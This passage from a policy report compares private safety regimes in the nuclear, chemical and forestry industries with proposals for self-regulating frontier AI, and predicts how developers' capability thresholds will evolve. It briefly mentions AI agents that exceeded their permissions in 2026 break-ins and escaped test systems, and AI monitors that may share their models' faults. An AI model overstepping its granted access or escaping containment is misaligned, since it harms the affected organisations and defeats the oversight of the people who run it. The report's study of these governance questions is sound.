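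By the end of November the heads of both companies were asking for rules that would also bind their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace of frontier development. He still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

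A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that the first limit would concern whether a developer can still reliably monitor what its model is doing, which OpenAI says becomes harder as models improve.

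OpenAI suggests defining the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

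## What do the three records predict for AI thresholds?

The records of chemicals, nuclear power and forestry suggest that thresholds won't hold a leading AI developer back for long unless a law backs them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the private regime that changed its members most, had seven advantages, and frontier AI has none of them in full. The records also suggest that national laws will take over parts of the thresholds well before a treaty does. These predictions rest on three famous cases, so most of them deserve only moderate confidence.

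### Seven conditions

American reactor owners more or less met all seven conditions in the table during INPO's first decades, while chemical and forest companies met only some of them.

| Condition | Best example from the older industries | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident would hurt every member of a small group | Any serious reactor accident could have closed every owner's plants | Partly. Few companies lead, but one company's accident may send customers to its rivals |
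| Inspectors have full access | INPO's teams spend two weeks at a plant and watch crews work | Partly. Outside evaluators have started at Anthropic, with limits that protect trade secrets |
| Failure costs money | Owners of poorly graded reactors pay more for insurance | Only through fines in Europe and some American states |
| A public body can stop operations | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut Peach Bottom in 1987 | In Europe, for models on sale there |
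| Everyone accepts the same measure of performance | Reactor owners all count automatic shutdowns | No |
| Members don't race one another on the thing the rules limit | Most utilities were regional monopolies | No |
| No important company stays outside | Every company with a working power reactor belongs to INPO | No |

Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition about racing. In the 1980s most American utilities had regional monopolies, and state commissions set their prices. A utility that stopped a reactor for repairs had to buy expensive replacement electricity, but it did not lose customers to another utility. Deregulation later brought competition, which seems to have done little harm to safety, so competition doesn't necessarily ruin a private regime that already works. But a reactor that runs safely usually produces more electricity for its owner to sell, whereas a threshold requires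 an AI developer to withhold the capability it sells.

AI companies' fates may also be less closely tied than they seem. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, thinks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that one developer's accident could damage them all, as in nuclear power. But Trout also points out that governments increasingly see AI as critical to security and the economy, so they might rescue the industry after a disaster instead of punishing it. If companies expect a rescue, they have less reason to watch their rivals.

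Shared costs did not make reactor owners police one another either. Since 1975, federal law has required every owner to help pay for a serious accident at any American reactor, but only after the accident happens. Trout notes that the owners did not create an effective private regulator until after the Three Mile Island accident.

Outsiders matter more in AI than in the older industries, because one mistaken company can undo the caution of all the others. Trout applies the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when several people can each take a harmful step alone, the chance that somebody takes it by mistake grows with their number, even if they all mean well. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release and each developer able to build it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance of a release is 5% with one developer, about 23% with five and about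 40% with ten.

The number of developers able to build a given model also grows quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to build today would cost $10 million in two years, which many companies could afford.

Nobody yet inspects and grades AI developers as INPO does reactor owners. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern models while they run, concludes that voluntary action alone can't support the verification such governance needs. A company's proof of its own compliance means little unless a trusted third party vouches for it. The study concedes that an industry consortium could set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors to fill this role, much as reactor owners created INPO.

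The public backstop to self-regulation has improved recently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) observed that no institution could compel a leading developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. Since August the European Commission has been able to restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but this power would do little to stop a company from training one in California. American fines are small. California's maximum fine per violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that its law fully covers.

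Frontier AI also has no measure comparable to nuclear power's count of automatic shutdowns. Private standards are easiest to write when everybody wants the same result. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the example of steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats and killed people. The Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for them in 1836, and everybody wanted to prevent the explosions. AI companies and their critics still disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous and how to test for them.

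### Proposals that borrow from other industries

Several writers have proposed how to supply the missing conditions, and most of them draw on industries with good safety records. Simpson and colleagues take four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, case histories and regulators' documents. They address most of their recommendations to industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum. Because they chose two industries in which consortia had helped, their evidence can show how a successful consortium works but does little to explain why others fail.

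The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* has a similar limitation. It compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and in all four a public body can close the plant, ground the aircraft or take the product off the market. The comparison therefore doesn't show what companies do when no public body can stop them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, found that the work on domestic safety rules was "quite optimistic". Writers who had also studied Responsible Care might have been less optimistic. RAND studied a more varied set of seven American security regimes, including nuclear, chemical and health care ones. It questions whether voluntary commitments are adequate while companies compete, but warns that overly strict government rules could hurt small firms.

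**Compulsory membership.** In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) wants Congress to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities brokers. Every broker must belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can reject or change its rules. Thomas would give the Frontier Model Forum the same role in AI, under a new agency, and every company above a certain size would have to join. If a model scored too high on a test for biological risks, its developer would have to run more tests, and the forum could block the release. The agency could sue if the forum failed to act.

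This design would supply compulsory membership, penalties and a public backstop, at least within the United States. It would also remove the antitrust problem that limited the chemical makers' penalties and exposed Brazil's soy traders to a cartel case. Thomas is less convincing when he writes that the competitive structure left Anthropic no choice but to drop its pledge to pause. Anthropic also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and a new organisation would have the same difficulty. American membership rules would not bind a Chinese developer either, so the pressure to keep up would shrink but not disappear.

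FINRA's own field shows the risk of capture. In 1994 a scandal broke over Nasdaq dealers who had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. The Securities and Exchange Commission then demanded more outsiders on the boards of self-regulatory bodies. Thomas accepts that a body with perhaps a dozen very powerful members would need strong independent directors even more, but he thinks so few companies would also be easier to watch.

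**Voluntary membership with a reward.** Ball, a policy researcher, proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, and that developers could opt into yearly audits by one of them. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a developer's model could not sue the developer. The protection would not cover reckless behaviour or harm from the developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in in July.

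Ball wants the private bodies to compete, an idea he takes largely from Hadfield and Clark. The forestry record partly supports him, because competition with the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) made the timber industry's schemes stricter. But that happened because campaigners, retailers and the British government were comparing the schemes from outside. In Ball's market, developers choose which body certifies them, and they have a reason to prefer a lenient one. His remedy is to let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, in which case every developer it has certified loses its protection.

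The effectiveness of that remedy depends on how often the commission uses it. Suppose the protection is worth 50 units a year to a developer, and a lenient body costs it 4 units a year less than a strict one. The lenient body is the better choice unless it raises the yearly risk of losing the protection by more than 8 percentage points. Revocation would therefore have to be fairly common, but a commission would hesitate to use it because it would punish careful companies along with careless ones. The chemical makers' association could impose a milder penalty, expelling only the offender, but by 2000 it had never done so. Thomas adds that the peer pressure disappears if a private body has only a few members, as some of Ball's specialised bodies would.

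Trout would use compulsory insurance to create both a shared fate and a financial penalty. The law would require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together, as reactor owners do. Members of a mutual pay for one another's mistakes, so they have a reason to want inspectors in one another's laboratories.

Trout acknowledges that Three Mile Island's owner already had insurance against claims from the public from an ordinary insurer, but suggests that mutuals do the job better. The comparison is weak because INPO and tougher federal regulation arrived at about the same time as the mutual. The reactor owners' mutual covers damage to the owners' own plants. A model that helped someone build a weapon would leave its developer's property intact, so an AI mutual would have to cover harm to strangers, which is much harder to limit.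 Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Thomas doubts insurance for a similar reason, noting that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends voluntary standards, written in open processes with many parties, as a "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach. The paper draws on digital technology, where a company often gains by adopting a common standard because its products then work with those of other companies. An AI developer doesn't gain this kind of compatibility by respecting a safety threshold.

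Graeme Auld, one of the political scientists who studied forest certification, has also written about AI. *Governing AI through Ethical Standards* (2022), by Auld, Casovan and colleagues, describes how companies and campaigners use private rules to try to fend off states, push them towards particular rules, or inspire them by example. The paper judged that most work on ethical AI standards at the time aimed to push states. Two of its four authors worked at the Responsible AI Institute, whose AI certification programme, then in development, is cited as an example of pushing.

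The paper predicts that growing demand for governance, conspicuous AI failures and local variations in standards will disturb this pattern, but not which way they will push companies. It is therefore more useful for describing events than for forecasting them. The older records also show that one regime can do more than one of these things. INPO's accreditation system fended off a federal training rule in 1985 and became the basis of one in 1993. Similarly, Anthropic has asked for a national law on frontier AI and drafted a bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

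### Six predictions

Some of what follows has already begun, and only later events can test it. The table sets the end of 2028 as the deadline.

| Prediction | Support from the older industries | What would refute it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will write thresholds as procedures, not limits | Strong | Most leading developers adopt a numerical limit that outsiders measure and that obliges them to stop |
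| Thresholds will loosen under competition unless a law fixes them | Weak, though AI's own record supports it | Without a law, leading developers restore unconditional promises to stop and keep them while rivals go ahead |
| Developers will prevent conspicuous accidents better than gradual harm | Moderate | Independent figures show gradual harms falling as fast as conspicuous accidents |
| Regulators will inspect members of private schemes less | Moderate | Regulators examine members as often as similar companies outside |
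| Domestic law will absorb thresholds before a treaty does | Strong | A treaty limiting AI capabilities takes effect before any national law sets such a limit, or legislators repeal the existing laws and replace them with nothing |
| Newcomers will stay out | Strong | Most new developers near the frontier publish thresholds and admit outside auditors |

AI developers will probably promise procedures rather than firm limits, because companies can keep such promises whatever the results. Responsible Care set no emission limits, and the White House Accord sets no capability limits. The FSC did set firm limits, but campaigners held a third of its votes, so the prediction applies to rules that developers write without outsiders.

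Procedures can also be a sensible choice. Ball argues that limits tied to a model's characteristics soon go out of date. Many legal thresholds, for example, were written before reasoning models, which gain much of their skill in a later stage of training. Those thresholds would not have covered reasoning models, even though the models were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company and its practices instead.

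The older records give limited support to the prediction that AI developers will loosen their thresholds. Responsible Care grew stricter over time, and the FSC relaxed only some of its rules. The clearest support comes from the European paper and plastics industries, where control over voluntary agreements was weak once the threat of legislation had passed.

AI's own short record is more worrying, because Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. None of the older industries had to restrict the quality its customers were paying for. California's law may not stop developers from loosening their commitments, since it enforces only what a company chooses to promise.

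Members of Responsible Care may have had fewer accidents than they otherwise would have, but they polluted no less. Only one research team found the fall in accidents, so the evidence for it is moderate at best. AI incidents have prompted more pauses than thresholds have, which is consistent with self-regulation responding more to accidents than to gradual harm.

However, companies mostly learn to prevent accidents like the ones they have already seen. Reactor owners became much better at running their plants after Three Mile Island, yet Fukushima's staff set aside the lesson of the French flood. AI developers will probably get better at keeping their agents inside test systems, but they may do much worse with a kind of accident that nobody has had yet.

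Gradual harm could go unmeasured altogether. Trout mentions the collection of users' data and the growing number of cases in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. Without an AI equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, nobody could show that this prediction was wrong.

Members of Responsible Care received fewer planned inspections, and the NRC is cutting its routine inspections. In forestry, by contrast, the EU does not exempt certified wood from any checks.

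Governments do little AI inspection, so relief may come as legal protection instead of fewer inspections, as in Ball's plan. Europe offers a small test of whether signing a code brings lighter scrutiny. Meta did not sign the code of practice but must obey the same law as the companies that did, so outsiders can watch whether the Commission questions Meta more often. A difference would be hard to interpret, because the Commission might have other reasons to look at Meta.

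**Domestic law.** *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued, before the Seoul commitments existed, that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models but could build the infrastructure that formal regulation needs. INPO's accreditation and the FSC's audits both built such infrastructure, but slowly. The nuclear training rule came ten years after Congress asked for it, and the United States banned trade in illegally cut timber fifteen years after the FSC began.

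AI law has moved faster, though the companies still choose the level at which they would stop. The main reason to doubt that national law will come before a treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which led countries to pass their own laws. Chemical companies supported the convention when they had almost nothing to lose from a ban, but AI developers would lose a great deal from a limit on capability unless it also applied to their rivals.

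Small chemical firms, owners of small woods and reactor start-ups often stayed out of their industries' leading private schemes. In AI, not all the outsiders are small. Thomas noted in April 2026 that xAI was the only major American developer outside the Frontier Model Forum.

INPO and the soy moratorium gained nearly complete membership because a company that stayed out could not easily get insurance or sell its crop. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which every frontier developer needs. Ball opposes building monitoring into the chips because he thinks it would create a security hole and might let the government watch all AI computing. He prefers giving large data centres faster permits if they meet strict cybersecurity rules. A similar deal could require outside audits, but it would miss newcomers that need only modest computing power.

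### Reasons for doubt

People still study these three regimes because they became famous and lasted. Codes that collapsed quietly left fewer documents and are missing from this sample, so the three cases may make private rules look sturdier than they usually are. The chemical and nuclear regimes also grew out of disasters or near-disasters, which gave companies an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

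The seven conditions come largely from a single success, INPO, which had all of them, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. The NRC's power to close a plant may explain nearly all of INPO's success, as Peach Bottom suggests. The FSC is evidence against this, since certified logging companies in the Congo Basin seem to have protected large animals without a strong regulator behind them. Three cases are too few to settle which conditions matter.

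Few of the studies have a sound comparison group. Estimates for Responsible Care and forest certification vary considerably with the method, and the effect of INPO, the most encouraging case, is the hardest to measure.

The largest difference may be the kind of harm. The Three Mile Island accident ruined the reactor but released little radiation, so the industry received a severe warning with tolerable damage. Thomas stresses that some AI harms could be irreversible, in which case rules written after a first disaster would come too late. The break-ins of 2026 may turn out to be a similar warning, and they have already led to pauses and to calls from OpenAI and Anthropic for common limits. But they are a warning only about agents that exceed their permissions, and offer little evidence about other risks, such as a downloaded model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

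Self-regulation could also work better in AI than in the older industries. INPO's evaluators visited each plant every two years, while an AI developer can continuously record everything its systems do. Ball expects AI to write tests and monitor companies continuously, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of private inspection. But AI monitors might share the faults of the models they watch, especially if the same company trained both.
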